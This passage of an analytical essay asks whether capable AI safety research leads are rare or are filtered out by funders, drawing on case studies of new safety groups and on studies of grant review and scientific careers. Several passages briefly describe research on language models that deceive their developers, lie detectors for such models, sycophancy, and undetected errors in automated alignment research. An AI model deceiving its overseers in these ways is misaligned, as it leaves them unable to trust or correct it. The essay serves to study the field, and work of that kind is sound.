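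Coefficient Giving, the largest funder, seems to have come late. As of November 2025, Arb Research did not list it among the funders of Timaeus's main agenda. Less than a year later, Coefficient gave $160 million to Resolution, which contains most of the same people, as Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* explains. The grant took six weeks from the first conversation to confirmation. Critics can say that Coefficient overlooked a good team for two years, but Coefficient could reply that it waited until the methods worked on large models and someone with a long record was in charge. Geoffrey Irving, who heads Resolution, was chief scientist at AISI and had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind.

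### Cadenza Labs

Hänni's group had more difficulty with its project. It started from a method called contrast-consistent search, in which a researcher gives a model a statement and its negation, then looks for a pattern in the model's internal activity that assigns them opposite answers. If the pattern gives the statement a 90 percent chance of being true, it should give the negation 10 percent. Researchers don't have to label which statements are true, which would be valuable if a future model contained information its developers lacked. But other features of the text can separate the two statements in each pair just as well, so the method may find one of those instead of truth.

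The group had money from the Long-Term Future Fund until the end of September 2023. It applied for more at the end of October, without knowing when it would hear back. That year the fund put many good applications on hold. The group also asked other donors for enough to pay five people for six months. It received only a small part of that, which covered two people's living and travel costs at a shared office in Berkeley, some computing and a conference.

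The group still produced a paper. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes a way to group similar pairs of statements and remove what each group shares before searching for truth, so that irrelevant features mislead the search less often. It was accepted by a workshop at ICML, another leading machine learning conference. The group had hoped to post a preprint by the end of 2023, but the paper appeared in July 2024.

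Lack of money explains some of that delay, but the group also reported other problems. It had received no substantial feedback on its agenda, engineering and experiments had taken longer than planned, and most of its writing, apart from two early blog posts, was still in draft. An experienced supervisor could have helped with all of this. Hobbhahn expected new leads to make small mistakes like these, but we would also expect them if people need years of supervised practice to lead well.

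Cadenza Labs survived, but apparently not under Hänni. Its *Aletheia's Quest* (2026) is a competition in which teams build lie detectors for language models. Cadenza supplies the scientific leads, and Schmidt Sciences is among the backers. Hänni isn't one of the four organizers. They include Walter Laurito, whom the Long-Term Future Fund supported during the earlier work, and Sharan Maiya, who worked on the 2024 paper as a doctoral student. Laurito and Kieron Kretschmar have also built a benchmark called Liars' Bench, which they presented at a workshop described in *What We Learned at the FAR.AI Deception Workshop*. By 2026, the group had lasted about three years, moved to a related question, and trained at least one person who stayed.

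Hänni continued doing research, including work on *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024), which is about how a neural network could compute with more features than it has neurons. By December 2024 he was writing under the name Kaarel about whether deep learning approximates an idealized form of inductive reasoning. He seems to be a productive researcher who led a small team for a while. It is unclear whether he would have kept leading it with $500,000.

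Comparing the two projects can't separate good choices by funders from the effects of those choices. Both projects began with four people and only one got much money, but Timaeus also had Murfet, and its funders may have seen other differences. Funders also give money to groups that look successful, and that money pays for the work that makes them look successful.

### Apollo Research

Apollo Research is probably the best evidence for Hobbhahn's view, because he founded it without a record of running a similar organization. Its staff page now lists about 20 people, 12 of them members of technical staff. Apollo also has a head of AI governance, several policy researchers and an operations team. It has continued beyond its first grant and is best known for testing whether AI models deceive their developers.

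Apollo also seems to have narrowed its research. In May 2024 Hobbhahn, Hänni and six others published an interpretability paper. Several of them worked at Apollo, and of those, only Hobbhahn is still on its staff page. A young organization may drop one of its two main subjects to correct a mistake or to concentrate its effort, and making that decision is part of a lead's job.

One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey said that Apollo would not exist without the program. MATS quotes the remark among the effects its alumni reported, where it also mentions Timaeus. A few months of training can hardly have given Apollo's founders an ability they entirely lacked. The program may have introduced them to one another, persuaded a funder to trust them, or given them enough confidence and practice to start. Only the last would be evidence that research leads form slowly, and the remark doesn't make clear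 which of these happened.

### Incubators and new calls for founders

Incubators such as Catalyze Impact, Seldon Lab and Constellation, a research center in Berkeley, ought to have better records, because they choose founders before there is an organization to judge. But Zurek knew of none that had published anything about a lack of promising founders, and a list of the groups an incubator has started would not show whether promising founders are scarce.

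In an invented example, an incubator accepts 10 founders out of 200 applicants, and 7 of their groups are still running two years later. Critics would say this shows that many capable founders are waiting for help, while employers would say that the incubator took the best 5 percent and three of their groups still closed. If the ten applicants who narrowly missed a place had started 6 lasting groups on their own, the incubator would have added little. If they had started none, either the incubator chose well or its help was essential.

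Coefficient Giving is now trying to find founders itself through *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to start ambitious AI safety initiatives on problems that the foundation thinks nobody has taken responsibility for. The approach resembles the Future Fund's list of projects it wanted someone to start, which attracted hardly any outsiders in 2022. Project Tailwind has a better chance, since far more people have now heard of AI risk and Coefficient doesn't have to spend its money within nine months. It is too new to have produced any results.

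### People the records leave out

Somebody had already chosen all of these people. MATS selected its fellows before they founded anything, and Hobbhahn knew enough about Hoogland's and Hänni's research to call it promising. Their records are therefore good evidence about people who have never led but pass this kind of screening, and give little reason to expect the same of people who fail it.

Failed groups are also much harder to find than successful ones. A founder whose group closes after a year has to look for another job and gains little by publishing what went wrong. One visible success is Quentin Feuillade-Montixi, who had no academic background when he joined MATS. He then helped METR evaluate GPT-4 before its release and co-founded PRISM Eval, which built an automated system for attacking AI models to find their weaknesses. His career shows that a person can found a safety company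 without academic credentials, but nobody knows how many others tried.

Nobody has tracked what happened to the people whom MATS, the funders and the incubators turned down, so no one can tell whether these groups found most of the people who could lead or only some.

The careers are still evidence against the strictest version of the scarce-ability explanation, that almost nobody could lead research. If that were true, MATS should not have produced around ten new organizations from about 275 alumni, even allowing for the companies among them and for Murfet's part in Timaeus. The careers are consistent with a weaker version, in which one person in twenty or fifty could lead, because MATS fellows are a selected group.

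Most of the evidence for the filtering explanation concerns funding. Lack of money left Cadenza's founders unsure whether they could continue. Timaeus did well, but it started with less than a third of what Hobbhahn would have given it. Still, both groups got some funding without a record of leading, so funders did not exclude all newcomers. The funding came in small sums and short grants, which may be enough for people who can live cheaply and tolerate the risk.

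Resolution's founders wrote that people acquire the judgment to choose good research through long experience and intensive mentoring. They also said that a shortage of experienced researchers for founding teams was one reason it was hard to spend money, and admitted that they might make the shortage worse by recruiting the same people. Even so, they don't plan to hire researchers who still need much mentoring. They recognise the downside of this, and asked for ideas about postdoctoral posts for younger people with their own research agendas.

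Resolution has enough money to try people out as research leads. The guaranteed part of its grant, $108 million, would pay for 72 groups of five for a year at Hobbhahn's highest rate. Coefficient instead gave it to a single organization, where a handful of research directors under Irving will choose their own directions and hire their own teams. The other $52 million depends partly on how well hiring goes. A few months after its launch, Resolution was approaching 30 staff, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 445*, but many of the first hires came from Timaeus and AISI. If most of its research directors also come from other safety groups, the grant will have moved leads around without adding many. If they come from universities and companies outside the field and do well, that would be good evidence that capable leads were already available and needed a well-funded place to work.

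## What studies of scientists show about rare ability and mistaken rejection

Economists and sociologists have tracked what happened to medical researchers after funders rejected them, but nobody has done this in AI safety. Public funders keep the scores they give to applications, and publication records cover thousands of scientists with careers of twenty years or more, whereas almost nobody has led AI safety research for that long.

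### Why a few scientists produce so much

In 1926 the mathematician Alfred Lotka counted papers in chemistry and physics. For every 100 people with one paper, he found about 25 with two and one with ten. If that pattern holds for every number of papers, 61 percent of authors publish only once and 6 percent publish ten papers or more. Very uneven results don't require very uneven ability, though people who think good research leads are rare can cite figures like these.

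The physicist William Shockley gave one reason in 1957. He listed eight things a scientist must do to publish a paper, including finding a good problem, recognizing a worthwhile result and deciding when to stop and write it up. Failure at any step can prevent publication, so he multiplied the eight abilities instead of adding them. By this calculation, a scientist who is 50 percent better than a colleague at every step will publish about 25 times as much (1.5 to the eighth power). A research lead's job is similar, since a good direction achieves little if nobody can turn it into projects. But two people can divide the steps, as a newcomer and an experienced mathematician did at Timaeus. Counting only people who could do the whole job alone would therefore underestimate how many programs the field could run.

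Early success also compounds, which sociologists call the Matthew effect. *Gender gaps in research productivity and recognition among elite scientists* explains that researchers choose what to read partly by the author's reputation, so two papers of equal merit get unequal attention. Grants can work the same way. Suppose two equally able researchers have one grant each and compete for 100 more. If a coin toss decided every grant, the chance that either would win 75 or more would be less than one in a million. If each researcher's chance of winning the next grant instead equaled her share of the grants so far, then about half the time one of them would win at least 75, and anyone who saw only the totals would think she was a much better scientist.

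Researchers may need a publication record to get their first grant. European Research Council Starting Grants are for people two to seven years past their doctorate, yet applicants already report about three to five publications a year, according to *Getting funded in a highly fluctuating environment*. BlueDot's profile of a research lead has the same problem because it includes publications and a strong network.

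### Separating ability from luck

Roberta Sinatra and colleagues tried to measure how much of a scientist's success is lasting in *Quantifying the evolution of individual scientific impact*, published in 2016. Their model gives each paper's impact, measured by citations, as a product:

impact = Q × p

Q belongs to the scientist and stays the same for a whole career. The other factor, p, is luck, and it varies randomly from paper to paper. The model is based on two facts about careers. A scientist's most cited paper was equally likely to be the first, the last or any in between, which suggests luck. But scientists whose best paper was very highly cited also tended to have better-cited papers in general, which luck alone would not produce. *Success and luck in creative careers* (2019) reports that the model also fits other creative careers, and that a high Q requires consistent success rather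 than one big hit.

The model supports the scarce-ability explanation to the extent that it includes a lasting difference between people, but it also implies that this difference is hard to see early on. Suppose, with invented numbers, that luck varies twice as much as Q on a logarithmic scale. The correlation with a scientist's Q is then 0.45 for the result of a single paper, 0.65 for the average of three papers, and 0.91 for the average of twenty. Someone with twenty papers is fairly easy to judge, but a lead's main output is a choice of research direction, which may take two years to succeed or fail. An employer would have only three results to go on after six years, and would need forty years to see twenty. Some people could therefore be much better leads than others without anyone being able to identify them reliably.

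The equal chance of an early or late hit seems to count against the slow-formation explanation. If scientists needed many years to learn to choose good problems, their best papers should come late. But supervisors usually choose the questions for students' first papers, and their judgment may make the early work look better than the students could have managed alone. The 2016 study also concentrated on scientists with long publishing careers, which leaves out people who never learned to work independently and quit.

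Q may not be fixed either. *Hot Streaks in Artistic, Cultural, and Scientific Careers* (2017) describes a version of the model in which a person's Q rises for a period. A funder who judged a lead outside such a period would underestimate what that person could do.

A more basic objection is that the model may be measuring fame rather than ability. *Stochastic modeling of scientific impact* (2021) starts from a model in which a scientist writing a paper picks several earlier papers at random, cites them and copies some of their references. Papers that already have citations then collect more, whatever their quality. The original version of this model didn't fit what Sinatra and colleagues found, but the paper argues that an upgraded version does, without assuming that some scientists are more talented than others. A lasting difference in citations could therefore come from a lasting difference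 in attention, though this doesn't make it likely that talent is irrelevant.

### Applicants just above and below the line

If a funder funds every application that scores 80 or more, applicants who scored 79 and 81 are probably about equally good, so any large difference between their later careers must come mostly from the grant.

*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Thijs Bol and colleagues, 2018) made this comparison for early-career researchers in the Netherlands. In the eight years after the funding decision, narrow winners received more than twice as much research money as people who had just missed, a difference of about €180,000. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research*, a review of such evidence, gives two reasons for the gap: winners had more resources to spend on further applications, and losers stopped competing. The second reason matters here because committees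 can't reject people who have stopped applying, so these people don't appear in any record of capable people turned away.

Wang, Jones and Wang (2019), in *Early-career setback and future career impact*, studied about 1,200 junior scientists who applied to the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, and scored just above or just below the cutoff for funding. A near miss predicted a more than 10 percent chance that the scientist would leave the NIH system for good. But among the near-miss scientists who stayed, about 16 percent of the papers they published over the next five years were among the most cited 5 percent in their field and year, compared with about 13 percent for the narrow winners.

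Wang, Jones and Wang tested whether the near-miss group did better only because its weaker scientists had quit. They removed the weakest performers from the winning group until it had shrunk by the same proportion, and the near-miss group still did better. They therefore think that failing may also have made some people work harder or learn something, though their test can't fully exclude other differences between people who persist and people who don't.

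The British study *Impact of early career medical research funding on subsequent publication outcomes* found that applicants who won an early grant later raised more research income than unsuccessful applicants, but overall their academic output did not otherwise differ. Among women, however, those who won grants gained more citations and influence than those who did not.

| Grants | Later money | Later research |
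|---|---|---|
| Dutch early-career grants | Winners got more than twice as much | Not the main comparison |
| NIH grants, junior applicants | Not the main comparison | Near-miss scientists who stayed wrote more highly cited papers |
| British early-career medical grants | Winners got more | No overall difference; women who won gained citations |

The Dutch and American results are compatible, because a scientist who narrowly wins a grant can attract more funding for years without doing better work than one who narrowly misses. This fits the filtering explanation, since these committees seem to have turned away people about as capable as some of those they funded.

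These findings are compatible with ability being scarce. The scientists near the funding line had doctorates and research records, and most applicants for such grants have already passed several rounds of selection. A committee that must choose between two good candidates will reject a good one, however rare good candidates are in the wider population. The studies can't show how common capable people are further below the line, because the comparison works only when the funded and rejected applicants are similar in quality.

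### How far reviewers agree

In *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018), Elizabeth Pier and colleagues asked 43 reviewers to assess 25 applications under conditions close to those of a real NIH panel. Two reviewers of the same application agreed no more closely than two reviewers of different applications. Their written comments did not match either.

Danielle Li and Leila Agha judged peer review much more favourably in *Big names or big ideas* (2015). They compared panels' scores for more than 130,000 NIH-funded grants with the grants' later results. A score one standard deviation worse was associated with 15 percent fewer citations and 19 percent fewer high-impact papers, even after they adjusted for the applicant's earlier record. The reviewers apparently knew something about the proposals that a CV would not have shown.

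Both results can be right, because NIH had eventually funded all 25 applications that Pier and colleagues used. Reviewers may be able to tell a good application from a bad one and still disagree about two good ones. Suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.40 across all applications. Among applications in the top fifth by true quality, the correlation would fall to about 0.13, because those applications differ much less in quality. With 25 applications, it would be hard to distinguish 0.13 from zero.

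Adding reviewers makes ratings more reliable, but it helps less in separating the strongest applicants. MATS typically had four ratings for each would-be mentor. With the invented figures above, real differences between applicants would account for 73 percent of the variation in the average of four ratings across all applicants, but only 37 percent within the top fifth. A panel can therefore make a useful first cut and then spend a lot of effort ranking the remaining applicants almost at random. Ferric Fang, Anthony Bowen and Arturo Casadevall found signs of this in 2016 when they reanalysed the NIH grants. Among applications with scores in the top fifth, where most funding decisions now fall, the scores predicted poorly which projects would be productive.

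Some funders now use lotteries for this reason. New Zealand's Health Research Council has awarded its Explorer Grants by lottery since 2013, after a panel checks that each proposal is suitable. The British Academy began a trial in 2022 of drawing lots among applications that meet its quality standard. A lottery saves reviewers from making distinctions they can't make well. It also creates funded and unfunded groups that differ only by chance, so a funder can later measure the effect of the funding. Most of the published evidence so far concerns who applies and whether applicants think the method is fair. It will take longer to find out whether the winners do better research than a panel's choices would have done.

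### What reviewers do with new ideas

In an experiment at a medical school, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned 15 of 150 research proposals to each of 142 expert reviewers (*Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, 2016). They measured a proposal's novelty by counting how many of its pairs of subject keywords had never appeared together in the medical literature. Reviewers gave lower scores to the most novel proposals.

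They also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own expertise, which counts against the criticism that established researchers reward work resembling their own. Perhaps experts see more flaws in work they know well. But in a separate study of NIH panels, Li found that reviewers favoured work related to their own and were also better at judging it. A funder who removed these reviewers to prevent favouritism would also lose their knowledge.

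The experiment did not follow the proposals to see which would have succeeded, so the low scores may have been correct. Highly novel projects probably fail more often. In *Bias against novelty in science* (2017), Jian Wang, Reinhilde Veugelers and Paula Stephan studied finished papers and found that highly novel ones varied more in how often they were cited. These papers were more likely than others to be among the most cited 1 percent, but they took longer to get there. A funder who checks results after two or three years would therefore undervalue them.

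### Talent that never reached a committee

All these studies start with people who applied. *Invisible Geniuses* (2020), by Ruchir Agarwal and Patrick Gaule, instead followed people who had competed in the International Mathematical Olympiad as teenagers. Their scores gave a measure of ability from before they chose a career. Competitors from every country attempt the same problems and receive a score out of 42, so their results can be compared.

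Each extra point scored was associated with about 2.6 percent more mathematics publications and 4.5 percent more citations, which is good evidence that differences in ability matter even among exceptional people. But competitors from low-income countries later published 34 percent less than equally talented competitors from rich countries, and received 56 percent fewer citations. Compounded at 4.5 percent a point, that citation gap is what one would expect from scoring about 19 points lower.

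The ability in this group was rare, and much of it was still wasted, so the scarcity of an ability doesn't prove that institutions are finding everyone who has it. Some competitors from poorer countries may have preferred medicine or business to mathematics, but poor pay and weak universities at home would have influenced that choice.

AI safety has no contest that identifies future research leads at eighteen. If it had one, researchers could count the high scorers who ended up far from Berkeley and London.

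### Funding that tolerates early failure

In *Incentives and creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two ways of funding successful biologists. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a large American charity, funds a person for five years, lets them change direction, and is fairly forgiving at the first review. If it decides not to renew, it reduces the money gradually. The usual NIH grant pays for a specified project over a shorter period, and a researcher whose project fails will struggle to renew it.

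The researchers compared HHMI investigators with similar scientists who had won prestigious early-career prizes but relied on NIH grants. The HHMI investigators published about 39 percent more papers than the comparison suggested they would have without HHMI's support, and nearly twice as many in the most cited 1 percent. They also published more papers that did worse than any of their earlier work, as you would expect if they were taking larger risks. HHMI may have picked scientists who were about to do well anyway, and part of the benefit may have come from the amount of money rather than its terms.

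This creates a problem for funders who want to try new leads cheaply. Paying in stages limits the loss if a founder is a poor choice, but it punishes the early failure that HHMI tolerates. A founder who must show results in six months has good reason to extend somebody else's agenda. HHMI could be patient because it chose people with excellent records, but a funder backing someone untested knows much less about them.

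Funders also need to know roughly how often new leads fail. *Outcomes of early NIH-funded investigators* (Haggerty and Fenton, 2018) followed 1,496 people who received their first major research grant from one NIH institute between 2003 and 2010. By 2016, 57 percent had won new funding of the same kind. The other 43 percent, about 640 people, had not, although a demanding panel had approved them all. Competition for money explains part of this, so the 43 percent did not all lack ability. If four in ten new AI safety groups closed, that alone would not show that their funder had picked badly.

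### Whether AI systems can supply the judgment

The studies so far treat research judgment as something only people have. Two tests from 2026 bear on whether AI systems could supply it, and their results seem to conflict.

The first study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), set AI agents to work on ten known faults in language models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). For each fault, five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 searched the literature, proposed a training method, tried it on a small model for about half an hour and saw its score. They shared their results and repeated this for up to 48 hours. The score was the share of the gap between the untrained model's performance and perfect performance that a method closed, averaged over three to five tests so that improving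 only one earned no credit. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities didn't count.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas for fixing seven of the ten faults from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours for each idea. On all seven faults, the agents found a method that beat the best human idea, taking 6.4 hours on average. At about $4 an hour for each agent, a 48-hour search by five agents cost $960 before computing costs, compared with $1,200 for eight hours of one researcher's time at $150 an hour.

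The comparison favours the agents in two ways. Their figure is the best of roughly 150 scored methods, whereas there were about four human ideas for each fault. If both sides' ideas were equally good on average and their scores followed a bell curve, the best of 150 independent attempts would still land about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the best of four only about one. The researchers also never saw a result, so they couldn't correct their ideas. On three of the seven faults, no human idea both passed the check on general abilities and scored above zero. Even one trial might have let a researcher notice the damage and fix it. For these reasons, Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, and they add that stronger researchers might have done better.

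Their second, more surprising result is that 30 runs given a human idea to start from did about as well as 30 that chose their own. They call this a test of human "research direction", but the phrase covers much less here than it does in a research lead's job. The study's designers had already decided which faults mattered, which tests measured them, and what counted as success. They left the agents to choose a method, which is closer to what MATS calls an Iterator's work.

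The agents also proposed mostly familiar methods. On sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods used the same basic approach, which came from the main paper on the subject. Chen and colleagues could get more original methods by rejecting familiar proposals, and these did much better in one of two follow-up tests and worse in the other. If the field needs many different agendas, as Kidd argues, agents that follow the dominant literature won't supply them unless somebody pushes them to.

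METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), included tasks that depend on judgment and are closer to a lead's work. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review, AI models had to design new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

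The two results need not conflict, because no automatic score can measure whether the designer of an evaluation chose something worth measuring. Chen and colleagues' agents could try 150 methods and keep the best, but if a model proposed 150 evaluations, a person with good judgment would have to read them all.

METR's result may not last. Newsroom America also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. If none of the designs was useful, either that bar is lower than usefulness or the two findings refer to different sets of designs. It would also help to know how many evaluations designed by junior researchers METR's staff would consider useful. If they would consider almost none useful, the test would show that the job is hard, not that people have an ability the models lack.

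OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents completed 46 percent of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23 percent in March. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) says they still struggle with research judgment and planning experiments. The agents also struggled with some work that needs engineering skill more than research taste. They succeeded at only 25 percent of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models, compared with 79 percent of those that involved monitoring training runs.

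If agents take over running experiments, the field may need people who can check the agents' work even more than people who can think of experiments. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much of alignment research is hard to supervise. Automated research could therefore contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, and developers would wrongly believe that they had made a model safe. Geoffrey Irving, one of the paper's authors, works at Resolution, which is recruiting experienced researchers. The paper describes possible failures without estimating how common they are, but it extends Kidd's worry about a weak lead whose team works on something irrelevant, since a lead with fifty agents could make the same mistake much faster.

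### A small field without agreed measures

Of these findings, reviewers' disagreement probably applies best to AI safety. NIH reviewers share textbooks, standard methods and decades of results, yet they couldn't agree on which good proposals were better. AI safety reviewers have less in common, so their rankings of good applicants are unlikely to be more reliable. They probably also give novel proposals low scores, although a young field has fewer settled views for a new idea to contradict.

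Li and Agha's evidence in favour of reviewers applies poorly to AI safety. The reviewers' scores predicted citations, which in AI safety may mostly show what other safety researchers like. A panel could predict citations very well and still choose research that does nothing to make advanced AI safer. The same doubt applies to the Q-model and to the benefits of HHMI's patient funding, since both depend on citations.

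The near-miss studies probably make rejection look less harmful than it is in AI safety. A medical researcher who narrowly misses a grant often has a university post and can apply again next year. A would-be founder rejected by Coefficient Giving may have no salary and no other funder of similar size to approach. A larger share of capable founders will therefore leave the field, and fewer will stay long enough to show that the funder was wrong.

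The Olympiad study is a reason to search more widely for leads, but it can't be used to estimate how many the field is missing. This is because written tests can identify mathematical talent early, while leading a team takes skills that teenagers aren't tested for.

The field's small size also makes any of this research hard to repeat. Suppose backing near-miss applicants raised the share who lead good programs from 10 to 30 percent, a very large effect. A study would still need about 60 people with backing and 60 without to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it, and its organizers would first have to agree on what a good program is.
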